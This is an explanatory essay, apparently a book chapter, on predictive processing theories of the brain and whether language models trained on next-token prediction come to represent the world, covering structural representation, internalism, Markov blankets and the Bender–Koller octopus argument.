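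Networks may also have a built-in bias toward representing separate causes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five small processes into a single stream of tokens, with nothing to indicate that there were five. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained transformers used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes interacted in a way that made predictions from separate tracking somewhat less accurate, the networks still learned the separate representation first and only later expanded it.

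If the world consists largely of separate parts, this preference should help a network find them. But it cannot help a network choose between worlds A and B. Each has two independent causes, so neither description is more economical.

### A theorem about next-token prediction

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, apply this kind of reasoning to language models. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic or sentiment, give rise to both the preceding text x and the next token y. Once the concepts c are known, the preceding text provides no further information about the next token:

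p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The sum runs over every combination of concepts. The concepts can depend on one another in any way, but they come in distinct values and not in degrees. From this, the researchers derive an approximate formula for f(x), the final internal state from which a language model calculates its forecast:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracket holds the logarithm of the probability of each possible combination of concepts, given the text so far. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text, so each number in the model's internal state is roughly a weighted sum of these logarithms plus a constant.

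The derivation uses two expressions for the probability of the next token. A language model calculates it from f(x) and a fixed list of numbers for each token, while Bayes' theorem gives it in terms of the concepts. If the model predicts perfectly, the two expressions are equal. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one reference token from the equations for others leaves a set of linear equations that can be solved for f(x).

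The result depends on several conditions:

- The model matches the true probabilities of the next token.
- There are enough tokens with sufficiently different lists of numbers for the equations to have a unique solution.
- The text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- Swapping one of the tokens used in the equations for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, with or without the preceding text.

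Liu and colleagues consider the condition about differences between tokens mild, but concede that the condition about stable concept probabilities is hard to verify in practice. Their theorem also applies only to a model's last layer.

Even if all the conditions hold, it is not always possible to recover the concepts from the internal state. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, while a typical language model's internal state has only thousands of numbers, so many different sets of probabilities for those combinations must lead to the same state.

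The formula also does not determine how the combinations divide into concepts. Suppose a text is about a dog or a cat that is asleep or awake. The natural concepts are the species and whether the animal is asleep. But species could also be paired with an odd concept that applies to sleeping dogs and waking cats. Both pairs distinguish the same four cases with the same probabilities, so the theorem fits them equally well. Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on existing language models using 27 contrasts that other researchers had already drawn up. That test could show that the models' states reflect these human concepts, but not that prediction had distinguished them from every alternative.

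*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) contains a similar theorem, which assumes that the preceding text alone leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. This is plausible after several pages about a dog, but not after "The animal began to". *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) studies the predictive summary itself and makes no claim about human concepts. A finite-dimensional sufficient statistic is enough for ideal next-token prediction, but fitting it to data determines it only up to an invertible transformation. Such a transformation loses no information, but it can mix the dimensions, as the change from World A to World B does.

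### The brain in a vat

The extreme case is an old philosophical thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and connects its nerves to a computer. The computer sends the brain exactly the signals it would receive in a body beside a garden wall with a dog behind it, and adjusts them whenever the brain tries to move. In the equation s = g(c) + noise, c is now the state of a computer program and g is the process that turns it into nerve signals, but s is unchanged. The brain therefore makes the same predictions as it would in a body, with the same errors and corrections. Even acting on its predictions, as active inference proposes, would not reveal the difference.

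To predict the barking well, both brains would still have to learn to track something that changes as the dog's distance does. The program must contain something that changes in the same way, or it could not supply the right signals. A brain can learn this pattern through prediction, but not whether a dog or a program produces it.

Most people would say that the brain in the body still knows about dogs. If they are right, its internal states must be about dogs because of something besides successful prediction, perhaps because real dogs caused them. The same reasoning applies to a text predictor. Its text could in principle have come from a source with no connection to dogs, but that possibility alone doesn't show that the predictor knows nothing about them.

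## Structural resemblance and what a predicting brain represents

Suppose some activity in a listener's brain increases whenever the dog behind the wall comes closer. The same activity increases with the loudness of the barking and the movement of the eardrum, and in the vat it increases with a number in the computer. Because the activity tracks all of these equally well, tracking alone doesn't make it about the dog. Most philosophers who think predictive brains represent the world look for the content of such a state in the generative model it belongs to, and they usually compare this model to a map.

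A dot on a railway map stands for a station, though it doesn't look like one, because the dots have roughly the same arrangement as the stations and travellers rely on this arrangement. On this view, a brain's model stands for the brain's surroundings because the model's parts relate to one another as things in the surroundings do, and because the brain uses this match. Philosophers call such a model a *structural representation*.

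### Why a generative model might count as a map

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey complained that cognitive scientists call almost anything between a stimulus and a response a representation. He asked them to show that the state in question actually stands in for something. In his view, the frog's fly detector fails this test. A fly makes a cell fire and the firing makes the tongue shoot out, so the cell is only a link in a causal chain, like the trigger of a gun. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, argued that generative models pass the test because they share four features with maps.

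One condition is structural similarity. At least some parts of a map must correspond one-to-one with parts of the terrain, and some relations on the map must correspond to relations in the terrain. For example, if dot A is closer to dot B than to dot C, then building A is closer to building B than to building C. In a generative model, the relations are probabilities rather than distances. In Gładziejewski's example, an animal's model contains a variable for tigers that predicts roars and stripes about as strongly as real tigers produce them, and that affects the variable for humans much as tigers affect humans. It also has a higher prior probability than the variable for toy tigers, if real tigers are more common than toy ones where the animal lives.

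A key also has to match its lock to open it, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore requires all four features together. The map must guide its user's actions, and those actions must succeed because the map matches the terrain. A brain that mistakes a live tiger for a toy, for example, will probably act badly. In 2017 Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski developed this condition using the example of rats that find their way through mazes with maps in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. The match between map and maze has to help explain why the rats succeed.

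A map is also useful when the terrain is out of sight. A driver can use one to prepare for a turn around the next corner, and someone in Europe can use one to study the streets of Tokyo. Generative models have the first kind of use whenever they predict the next input. Gładziejewski thinks it likely, though not yet certain, that they can also run with no input from the thing they represent. He notes that imagining something activates brain areas that normally serve perception, and that some researchers explain dreams as the model running on its own.

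Finally, the user of a map can find out that it is wrong. Travellers usually can't compare a whole map with a whole city, but they notice when they end up in the wrong place. A brain similarly notices when its predictions fail. But neither kind of failure shows what went wrong. The map may be bad, or it may be good and the traveller may be in Brooklyn but think they are in Upper Manhattan.

### Content from the whole model

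In 2018 the philosophers Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy developed this idea into an account in which the model as a whole represents an environment by sharing its causal structure. Each state gets its content from its role in the model and doesn't have to resemble anything itself. The state for "dog" is about dogs because it predicts barking at the levels below, becomes more probable in some settings than in others, and interacts with the state for the owner who takes the dog for walks. The connections between states work like the inference from "It's raining" to "The street is wet", which follows a regularity in the world.

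This has two consequences. Nobody can settle the content of one part without settling the contents of the others, and content depends on what happens inside the system, a position philosophers call *internalism*. Kiefer and Hohwy defend internalism by pointing to imagination. People can plan a route through a town that doesn't exist, so a model must be able to represent a merely possible environment. On their view, perception is the special case in which the brain applies its model to the actual environment. The correlation between the dog state and real dogs is then a useful clue to what the state is about, but it doesn't give the state its content.

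Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, accept the resemblance account for the model itself, but think the predictions and errors passing between its levels get their content from their functions. They propose that a prediction represents a state of the world and an error represents how far off the prediction was.

### Two ways to measure a mistake

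A theory of content has to allow for mistakes, and Kiefer and Hohwy measure them with a standard quantity, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It indicates how far one set of probabilities, q, departs from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h)]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses *h*. The result is zero if the two sets agree and positive if they differ.

Suppose a brain has two hypotheses, dog and sheep, about a pale shape in a field at dusk. According to its model, the animals are equally common there, and such a shape has a probability of 0.2 if the animal is a dog and 0.6 if it is a sheep. Bayes' theorem then gives:

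p(dog) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The brain can't usually calculate this exactly, and its first estimate, q, gives each animal a probability of 0.5. Unknown to the brain, the farmer has sold most of the sheep, and nine out of ten animals in the field are now dogs. If the model is right about how the animals look at dusk, the actual frequency of dogs among such shapes is:

c(dog) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

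| | Dog | Sheep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain's first estimate (q) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact answer under the brain's model (p) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Actual frequency (c) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure compares the brain's estimate with the exact answer under its own model:

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.5 ln (0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.14

The brain can lower this divergence without knowing the exact answer, because the divergence is the penalty in free energy. While the signal and the model stay the same, any fall in free energy must come from a fall in the divergence.

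The external measure compares the model's answer with the world:

KL(p ‖ c) = 0.25 ln (0.25/0.75) + 0.75 ln (0.75/0.25) ≈ 0.55

Only an outside observer who knew the actual frequencies could calculate this. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the brain revises its estimate to 0.25 for dog and 0.75 for sheep, the internal measure falls to zero, but the estimate's divergence from the actual frequencies rises from 0.14 to 0.55. The estimate gets worse because the brain has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the field.

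The brain can improve its model by learning. Some of the shapes it took for sheep will bark, and these errors will gradually raise its prior probability for dogs. Once the prior reaches 0.9, the model gives a dog a probability of 0.75, and the external measure is also zero. Kiefer and Hohwy expect this to happen in general, because the world produces the signals that correct the model. Even with an accurate model, a brain that settles on "dog" every time will be wrong on about one such evening in four.

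Kiefer and Hohwy's optimism depends on the signals being able to reveal their causes. They rejected an older measure, which only compares the signals a model predicts with those that arrive, partly because two different networks of causes could produce the same signals. But they thought the chance of this was negligible in real cases. Locatello and colleagues' theorem about rival sets of causes gives reason to doubt this. A brain that modelled World A as if it were World B could bring the internal measure to zero and never meet an error that would correct it. Brains may avoid this if evolution has given them suitable assumptions, or if they can change the causes themselves and observe the effects, but measuring divergence doesn't guarantee either.

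Kiefer and Hohwy also consider a simpler brain that has a single hypothesis for both animals. If local dogs stand about 50 centimetres at the shoulder and local sheep about 80, a single bell curve would peak at 65, a height that hardly any of the animals have. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that this brain misrepresents the world, rather than merely failing to learn a distinction. They accept that this conflicts with ordinary ways of speaking. Their conclusion would also mean that a frog with one hypothesis for flies and bees is slightly wrong even when it catches a fly.

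### What the mathematics leaves open

The internal measure in the example would still be 0.14 if the two hypotheses were rain and snow. It shows how far one set of probabilities is from another, but someone has to supply the labels "dog" and "sheep" separately. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, draws a distinction that helps here, and Wiese's *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* applies it to the brain.

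Egan's example is a cash register. When a customer buys an apple for one euro and a pear for one euro, the machine enters a state for 1 twice and then a state for 2. These numbers are the states' *mathematical content*, which follows from describing the machine as an adder. The states also represent the price of the apple, the price of the pear and the total due, which Egan calls their *cognitive content*. The states for the two prices have the same mathematical content, so the arithmetic can't distinguish the apple's price from the pear's.

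In predictive processing, the mathematical contents include estimates, predictions, errors and precisions, but Wiese points out that they need not include probabilities. For example, the listener who estimated the dog's distance at 14 metres used only two distances and their precisions. So a scientist who finds that a brain behaves as the theory predicts can't assume that its cells represent probabilities.

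The mathematics still limits what a state can be about. If the theory is right that attention is the weighting of errors by precision, then a precision estimate has to be about the reliability of some signal. A state at a low level of the hierarchy, which changes within a fraction of a second, is unlikely to be about something as slow as the arrival of spring. But these limits come from the details of the theory. Wiese argues that the general scheme does little to narrow down what a state is about, because other theories on which the brain simulates its body and surroundings have relevantly similar mathematical contents. The formula that gives 14 also doesn't determine whether the result is a distance in metres or a temperature in degrees.

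Egan thinks that researchers assign cognitive contents partly to suit what they want to explain. Wiese doesn't go that far, and leaves open that facts about the system and its surroundings could determine these contents. Kiefer and Hohwy propose one account of which facts these are.

### Doubts about whether the brain has a map

Nicoletta Orlandi argues that a predictive brain needs hardly any representations. She treats a prior as a bias that makes the visual system more likely to respond in one way than another. When light from a continuous edge reaches the eye, the system tends to settle on a single contour because evolution and experience have adapted it to scenes where such patterns usually come from single contours. The bias isn't a statement about contours that could be true or false. Orlandi adds that in normal conditions the light carries enough information to determine what the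 animal sees, so researchers can explain perception by studying the statistics of natural scenes.

Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a single prior isn't a map, but reply that the network of hypotheses is. They also think Orlandi's explanation is incomplete. The fact that a contour is the most likely cause of some light doesn't explain how a brain that receives only the light comes to respond as if a contour were there. They explain this by saying that the brain's model has taken on the structure of the world. This answers the objection about priors, but it makes their account depend more heavily on the claim that something in the brain has that structure.

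Facchin argues against that claim in *Are generative models structural representations?*. Gładziejewski describes a generative model as a network of variables joined by probabilities, and such networks do resemble the things they model. But they are abstract mathematical objects, and whatever represents tigers in a brain has to be physical, or it couldn't affect behaviour. Researchers have matched some of these networks to the anatomy of the cortex, but this doesn't solve the problem, because those networks describe how brain areas exchange messages, not how tigers behave.

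Facchin thinks artificial networks, which engineers can inspect in full, count against the idea that such systems represent by structural resemblance. A network that learns to recognize dogs and then sheep stores both abilities in the same weights, so no weight corresponds to one feature of the world the way a dot on a map corresponds to one station. He thinks the problem remains if we count only some of the network's parts. Training improves a network by changing its weights, so if the network represents by resemblance, the weights should be part of what resembles the world.

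Kiefer and Hohwy's version avoids some of this because it locates the structure in patterns of brain activity and the causal relations between them. Facchin grants that this gives each pattern a definite content. But he objects that it makes the whole brain the map, and that this map is never detached because a brain is always in causal contact with the world. Gładziejewski's own standard for detachment seems looser. He counts a driver following an electronic map as partly detached, even though the driver watches the road throughout, and a brain that predicts what is around the corner would also qualify.

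Facchin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if a state's role in the network already settles its content, its resemblance to the world adds nothing to that content. Kiefer and Hohwy hold that the same connections supply both the role and the resemblance, since a brain that infers wet streets from rain is following a real regularity, and its actions succeed because of this. Facchin replies that a resemblance also arises as a side effect on theories that base content on causes, so resemblance isn't what gives the states their content. If he is right, Kiefer and Hohwy have misdescribed their own theory, but a brain on their account would still have states that are about things such as dogs. Facchin concludes only that nobody has justified the claim that generative models are structural representations, and he allows that brains may have representations of another kind. In *Predictive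 processing and anti-representationalism* he goes further, arguing that nothing in a simple robot "brain" that predicts its input and acts on its predictions qualifies as a representation, and that the "brain" instead has a practical grasp of how its movements change its input.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, also put action first. Friston is the neuroscientist behind active inference. The paper argues that the debate has confused an organism's best guess about what is causing its input (q in the example) with its generative model. The best guess has a physical basis in the organism's internal states, but the generative model does not. The model describes what the organism expects, given the kind of creature it is, and the organism makes these expectations come true through its behaviour. When someone moves a hand, nothing outside them corresponds to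 the movement until they make it, so the model can't be a picture of something already there. It serves to control action and keep the organism alive.

This is compatible with much of the representational account. Ramstead and colleagues say that internal states are structurally similar to the environment and that the organism uses this similarity to guide its actions. They also grant that the map-like reading accurately describes some other theories of the Bayesian brain. And since Gładziejewski requires his maps to guide action, a model that serves control may still represent something. Their main disagreement with him is about which part of the theory deserves to be called a representation.

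### Whether the brain is shut off from the world

Even if the brain does have a map, it can check that map only against its own sensory input. A listener explains a noise by supposing that there is a dog, and the noise is then the evidence for the dog. They can look over the wall to make sure, but that only gives them more input, which the same model has to explain. Hohwy calls such a system *self-evidencing*, because the observations it explains become the evidence for its model. In *The self-evidencing brain*, he draws the strong conclusion that a boundary separates the brain from the causes of its input, including causes in the rest of the body. On this view, the mind is on the inner side of the boundary, "inferentially secluded from the world", and action is one more way of dealing with sensory input.

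In a 2017 paper, Clark argued that having a predictive brain doesn't imply that the mind stops at the skull. He thinks that such brains can be parts of larger circuits that run through the body and its surroundings, and that acting is part of what puts a person in touch with the world. One of his examples in *Surfing Uncertainty* is a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player can reach the ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady speed, without calculating where it will land. The brain still predicts and corrects its input, but what it achieves depends on a loop that includes the legs, the field and the ball.

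Hohwy can reply that the player has only the ball's changing image as evidence. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what the player's brain represents. Astronomers have only the light and other signals that reach their instruments from a distant star, and their theories are still about the star.

Part of the dispute concerns *Markov blankets*. In active inference, a Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. The outside can affect the inside only through sensory states, and the inside can affect the outside only through active states. *The Markov Blanketed Mind* directly challenges Hohwy's claim that this boundary encloses the mind within the brain. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) argues more generally that the mathematics can't establish where a mind ends without additional philosophical premises. If a blanket can be drawn around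 a single cell, a brain or a whole animal, we need some other criterion to decide which one marks the edge of the mind.

In his 2026 book *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy describes people in terms that Clark could partly accept, as inescapably part of the causal order but living in "profound epistemic solitude". The brain in the vat shows what is still in dispute. Its model is the same as that of the brain beside the garden wall, so on Kiefer and Hohwy's internalist account its states have the same contents. When it estimates that there is a dog nearby, it is mistaken if the state is about dogs, but correct if the state is about whatever has the right place in the causal structure, since part of the computer program fits that description. The external measure can't be used to choose between these readings, because calculating it requires already knowing what each hypothesis is about. If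 Clark is right that acting on things helps put a mind in contact with them, the two brains are in contact with different things, one with a dog and the other with a computer. Hohwy could agree about the causes and still point out that neither brain can find out which of the two it is.

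## Treating text as the signal to be predicted

Clark had already applied the theory of the brain to language in his 2016 example of a learner who picks up grammar by predicting the next word. He grouped this task with detecting coffee cups, as a more advanced form of what an animal does when it predicts a changing scene to spot predators. But unlike a text predictor, his learner could also see and touch things and had experiences beyond language.

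The blogger Scott Alexander draws the full comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He describes the brain as a predictor of the next "sense-datum", or piece of sensory input, and calls this "a very close (not exact) analogue" of predicting the next token. Knowing about tigers helps a person predict a pounce, and Alexander thinks a network that predicts text probably ends up with a model of the world for similar reasons. He leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for another essay. We can look for them by checking each premise of the sensory argument against text: hidden causes shape the signal, the signal itself corrects the learner, the learner has many levels, and the causes leave traces in the signal's statistics.

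### From an event to a token

The process that turns causes into signals, written earlier as *g* in s = g(c) + noise, has more steps for text than for sight:

Seeing: object → light → retina

Reading: event → observer → writer → selection of texts → tokens

When someone sees a dog, light bounces off the dog and lands on the retina. Before a sentence about the dog reaches a text predictor, someone has to notice the dog, someone has to write about it, developers have to choose the text for training, and a program has to split it into tokens. The first premise therefore holds for text, but text has more causes. To predict how a lost-dog notice continues, it helps to know how dogs get lost, how worried owners write and what such notices usually include.

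Unlike light, a person in the chain can produce "The dog barked" by mistake, as a lie or in a novel, when nothing resembling a barking dog was there. Writers also leave out what readers already know, and a dog that bites a postman is more likely to get into a newspaper than a dog that sleeps all afternoon. How often something appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how often it happens. Details that the observer missed are lost unless someone else recorded them.

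The selection of texts matters too, because it can include the same report many times. Suppose a drive takes either two or three hours, both equally likely at first, and a writer gives the right figure 80 per cent of the time. If three independent writers all give two hours, the probability that they are right is:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 0.98

If the second and third writers copied the first, the probability that their claim is true is only 0.8. Copying also lowers the chance that a fourth, independent writer will give two hours, from about 0.79 if the first three wrote independently to 0.68. A good text predictor would therefore benefit from noticing who copies whom, as well as from knowing about roads.

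A longer causal chain between a system and the world doesn't by itself prevent the system from learning about the world. Someone watching a dog on live television sees it through a camera, a transmitter and a screen, and can still learn what the dog is doing. Seeing the dog in person also leaves out information, such as what its far side looks like.

*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) extends predictive coding from a single brain to a society, starting from the fact that the middle links in the chain are people whose own brains predict the world. Each person learns an internal model by perceiving and acting, and a shared language emerges as people communicate, in a process the researchers describe as Bayesian inference spread across many minds. Language then encodes what they call a collective world model, and a language model decodes it from text.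 On this account, a language model learns about people's combined models, not about the world directly. That would explain how text can carry knowledge of the world, but it leaves open how much of that knowledge a given model recovers and which link in the chain the model's states are about.

### Where the correction comes from

A text predictor learns by correcting its predictions against the next token. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), doubts that this is the right kind of correction. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that their training contains no "ground truth". Patel objected that next-token training does involve making a prediction and then updating on it. Sutton replied that the next token is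 what the model should say, whereas a real prediction would be about what the world does in response.

Part of this objection concerns finished chatbots, which don't adjust their weights when a user's reply is unexpected. During pretraining, predictions are compared with the actual next token, and the weights change with the errors. Sutton counts prediction among the basic ways animals learn. His stronger point is about where the correction comes from. The dog's noise corrects a listener who wrongly expects silence, but only a sentence that someone has written can correct a text predictor that expects a false one.

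But what a person would say and what will happen often coincide. A model that accurately predicts what an engineer would write about an overloaded bridge also predicts whether the bridge will collapse, provided the engineer is right. The two predictions differ where writers are mistaken or where nobody has written anything. The premise holds fully for the signal, but it holds for the world only as far as writers have corrected their expectations against the world.

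### Levels

Clark calls learning at many levels a vital ingredient, because the world has patterns at many scales of space and time. Text does too, from the spelling of a word to a plot that takes hundreds of pages. A transformer has many layers and can also look back at the exact words of earlier passages, which a brain can't do with past sensations.

In predictive processing, however, each level predicts the one below. A text predictor predicts only at the top layer, and the training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Clark saw two obstacles to this method, known as *backpropagation*. It needed examples that people had already labelled, and networks with many layers were hard to train. Next-token prediction doesn't need such labels, and engineers have largely solved the problem of training deep networks. So the premise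 fails if the levels have to predict one another, but it holds if it requires only that a network can represent causes at several scales, which is all the general argument about hidden causes needs.

### Traces in the statistics of words

The best evidence for the fourth premise concerns time and place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give the example of the seasons. "Ski" occurs together with "December" more often than with "August". They suppose that each word *i* has an overall frequency P(i) and a time of year tᵢ when it is most common. Its probability at time *t* is then:

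P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here *g* is a curve that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives the probability that they occur together:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

The time of year *t* no longer appears, but the function *K* depends on the gap between the two words' seasons. A learner that only counts how often words occur together can therefore work out how far apart in the year the two words belong.

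The researchers proved that simple models that learn from such counts will arrange the months in a circle. For historical years, which don't repeat, they predicted an open curve. Models trained on Wikipedia matched both predictions, and so did the internal states of large language models. When the researchers removed from the counts every case where two months occurred together, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because the other seasonal words were enough to place them. A handful of highly seasonal words could place the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not.

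This is strong evidence that a hidden cause can leave a recoverable trace in text, at least when it varies smoothly and affects many words. The proofs cover only the simple models, so the evidence for large language models is the observed match. The trace also depends on who wrote the text. Skiing is associated with December in the English Wikipedia because so many of the people who write about it live in the northern hemisphere, whereas in Australia people ski in July.

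### A map from travel times

A small example shows how predicting sentences could produce a map. Suppose a training text gives these travel times between four towns:

- A to B takes 2 hours.
- B to C takes 3 hours.
- A to C takes 5 hours.
- D to A takes 1 hour.
- D to B takes 3 hours.

The trip from A to C takes as long as the trips from A to B and from B to C together, so B can lie on the road between A and C. If A is at 0, then B is at 2 and C is at 5. D is one hour from A, so it is at 1 or −1. It is also three hours from B, so it is at −1. The trip from D to C, which is not in the text, should then take 5 − (−1) = 6 hours.

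If "6" comes next in a new sentence about this trip, a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, while a model that had memorized the five sentences and spread its guess evenly over ten numbers has a loss of 2.30. The layout also takes less memory than a list of pairs, because a thousand towns on a road have 499,500 pairs but only 999 positions to store once the first town is fixed.

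The five sentences don't prove the road is straight, though. The towns could also lie on a ring road, with one hour from D to A, two from A to B, three from B to C and four from C back to D. All five sentences would still be true, but the trip from D to C would take four hours. A straight road is the simpler guess, and one more sentence could show whether it is right.

Travel times can't distinguish the layout from its mirror image, with B at −2, C at −5 and D at 1, because every distance is the same in both. Flipping or rotating a layout also leaves the word statistics unchanged in Karkada and colleagues' theory. This doesn't matter for predicting travel times, but it would matter to a driver at A choosing which way to turn. Sentences such as "C is east of A" would settle how the layout relates to the word "east", but they wouldn't give the model an actual direction to turn in.

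Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, ran a larger version of this experiment. They scattered 1,024 invented places over a square 100 kilometres across, then further trained a small existing language model on sentences giving the distance and compass direction between pairs of places. The model's distances for the remaining pairs were off by an average of 0.11 per cent when the sentences covered 80 per cent of the pairs, and by 2.63 per cent when they covered 40 per cent. The researchers also trained a second network to predict the places' coordinates from the language model's internal states, using the true coordinates of most places. Its average error on the other places was about 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres before the language model was trained on the sentences.

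The model was worse at using its map. After further training on descriptions of routes, it found the exact shortest route between 84 per cent of the pairs in a test set of 200 places. The training routes had included these places, but never two of them in the same route. When the researchers left the places out of the training routes, the model never found the exact shortest route, although its routes began and ended much nearer the right places than those of a model that had skipped the first stage of training. The model also recovered poorly when the researchers moved it off its path. A program wrote every sentence directly from the true map, so the experiment left out the observers and writers who make ordinary text unreliable.

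*Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained language models on noisy distances and directions between five unidentified places, one of them Paris, and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. In multiple-choice tests, the models could then pick out the right country and city, even when the alternatives included neighbouring countries and other cities in the same country. The models had read about Paris in earlier training, so they had to match the new distances and directions to a place they could already describe.

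### Whether good prediction requires understanding

In 2023 Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether a system that predicts what people write could surpass people. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what in the world produces them, including the writers' thoughts and feelings.

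The mathematics of prediction supports this only in part, since a perfect predictor might not find the true causes if other causes would produce the same text. The word "well" also matters, because a model that mistook the ring road for a straight one would predict all five travel times perfectly and go wrong only on a sentence about D and C.

Sutskever sounded more cautious when he spoke to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A projection loses information, since a ball and a cylinder can cast the same round shadow. He also said that models generalize far worse than people, and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. These remarks don't contradict his earlier claim, since the models might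 not predict well enough yet, but they count against Alexander's "very close" analogy.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that predicting text cannot teach a system what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It handles small talk smoothly. Then the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, and later, facing an angry bear with only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "bear" refers to. They define meaning as the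 relation between a linguistic expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and the octopus has access only to the expressions.

The thought experiment combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction looks much weaker now than in 2020. Bender and Koller tried the message about the bear on GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless replies, but current chatbots handle such requests sensibly. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model is trained on many descriptions of bears and catapults. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on bad answers, because Bender and Koller could accept that an octopus with enough text to learn from would give good advice and still deny that it knew what a bear was.

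In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) first suggests that ChatGPT is a model of "our textual outputs", whereas a brain models the world. He then calls this contrast "a little too swift", because words already depict patterns in the world, such as those among looks, tastes and sounds, and so give these systems "a real window onto our world". He still thinks their access to the world is second-hand, since a text predictor can't act.

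Bender and Koller could answer that words depict these things only for readers who already know what the words stand for. A text predictor can learn that lemons are more like limes than like honey without tasting any of them. Clark's claim is plausible if he means that the predictor learns how tastes are related, as the circle of months shows it does for time, but harder to defend if he means that it learns what sourness is.

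The octopus example also poses a problem for the theory of the brain, because a brain receives only nerve signals, and yet people learn about coconuts. Bender and Koller look for the answer in how children learn language, which depends on attending to the same things as the adults who speak to them. But a child's brain also learns about those things and those adults only through nerve signals.

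## Whether a text predictor's states are about words, writers or the world

A theory of content should explain why a child's thoughts come to be about coconuts and not about nerve signals. We can then apply the same theory to a text predictor, whose states might be about coconuts, people's beliefs about coconuts, or only the word "coconut" and the words that usually appear near it.

### Why the frog's state is about the fly

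When a fly passes a frog, light reflects off the fly, a small dark spot moves across the frog's retina, and a nerve cell fires. The firing carries information about the fly, the light and the spot. Evolution doesn't obviously determine which of the three it represents, because a frog can detect a fly only by detecting its light, so selection for responding to flies was also selection for responding to that light. The problem of deciding which one the firing represents is called the distality problem. It differs from the problem raised by a bee that fools the frog, because bees and flies are alternative causes of the same spot, while the fly, the light and the spot are successive steps in one process.

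The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so steer them down into the oxygen-free mud where they need to be. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' orientation is about the mud, but not if it is about the local magnetic field, which did point that way.

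Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the state. The mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue has the function of feeding the frog, and it has succeeded in the past when the state coincided with food. Light and retinal images don't feed frogs, so on Millikan's theory the state is about food. Karen Neander (2017) looks instead at what the state responds to. She argues that the visual system evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to prey, not the other way round. On her theory, a toad's state is about something small, dark and moving.

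Peter Schulte argued in 2018 that Neander's account doesn't yet explain why the content lies outside the animal. His solution draws on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive a thing as the same when its effects on the senses change. A dog 50 centimetres tall takes up about 5.7 degrees of the visual field at 5 metres and about 2.9 degrees at 10 metres. A visual system that allows for distance can represent the same height both times. Changes in lighting and posture make the images differ even more, but they still have the same cause, the dog.

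A sceptic can answer that the state is about this image, or that image, or any other on a long list. Dretske replied to a similar objection that some animals can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so there is no complete list for the state to be about. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply works. But constancy gives a reason to think the state is about the dog, because the dog explains why these images and no others belong on the list.

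### Cats, text about cats and a barometer

The simplest theories of content say that a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. These theories seem to imply that a text predictor's states can't be about things like cats, which it never encounters. One of the two replies that Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is that cats cause text about cats, and this text causes the model's activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model.

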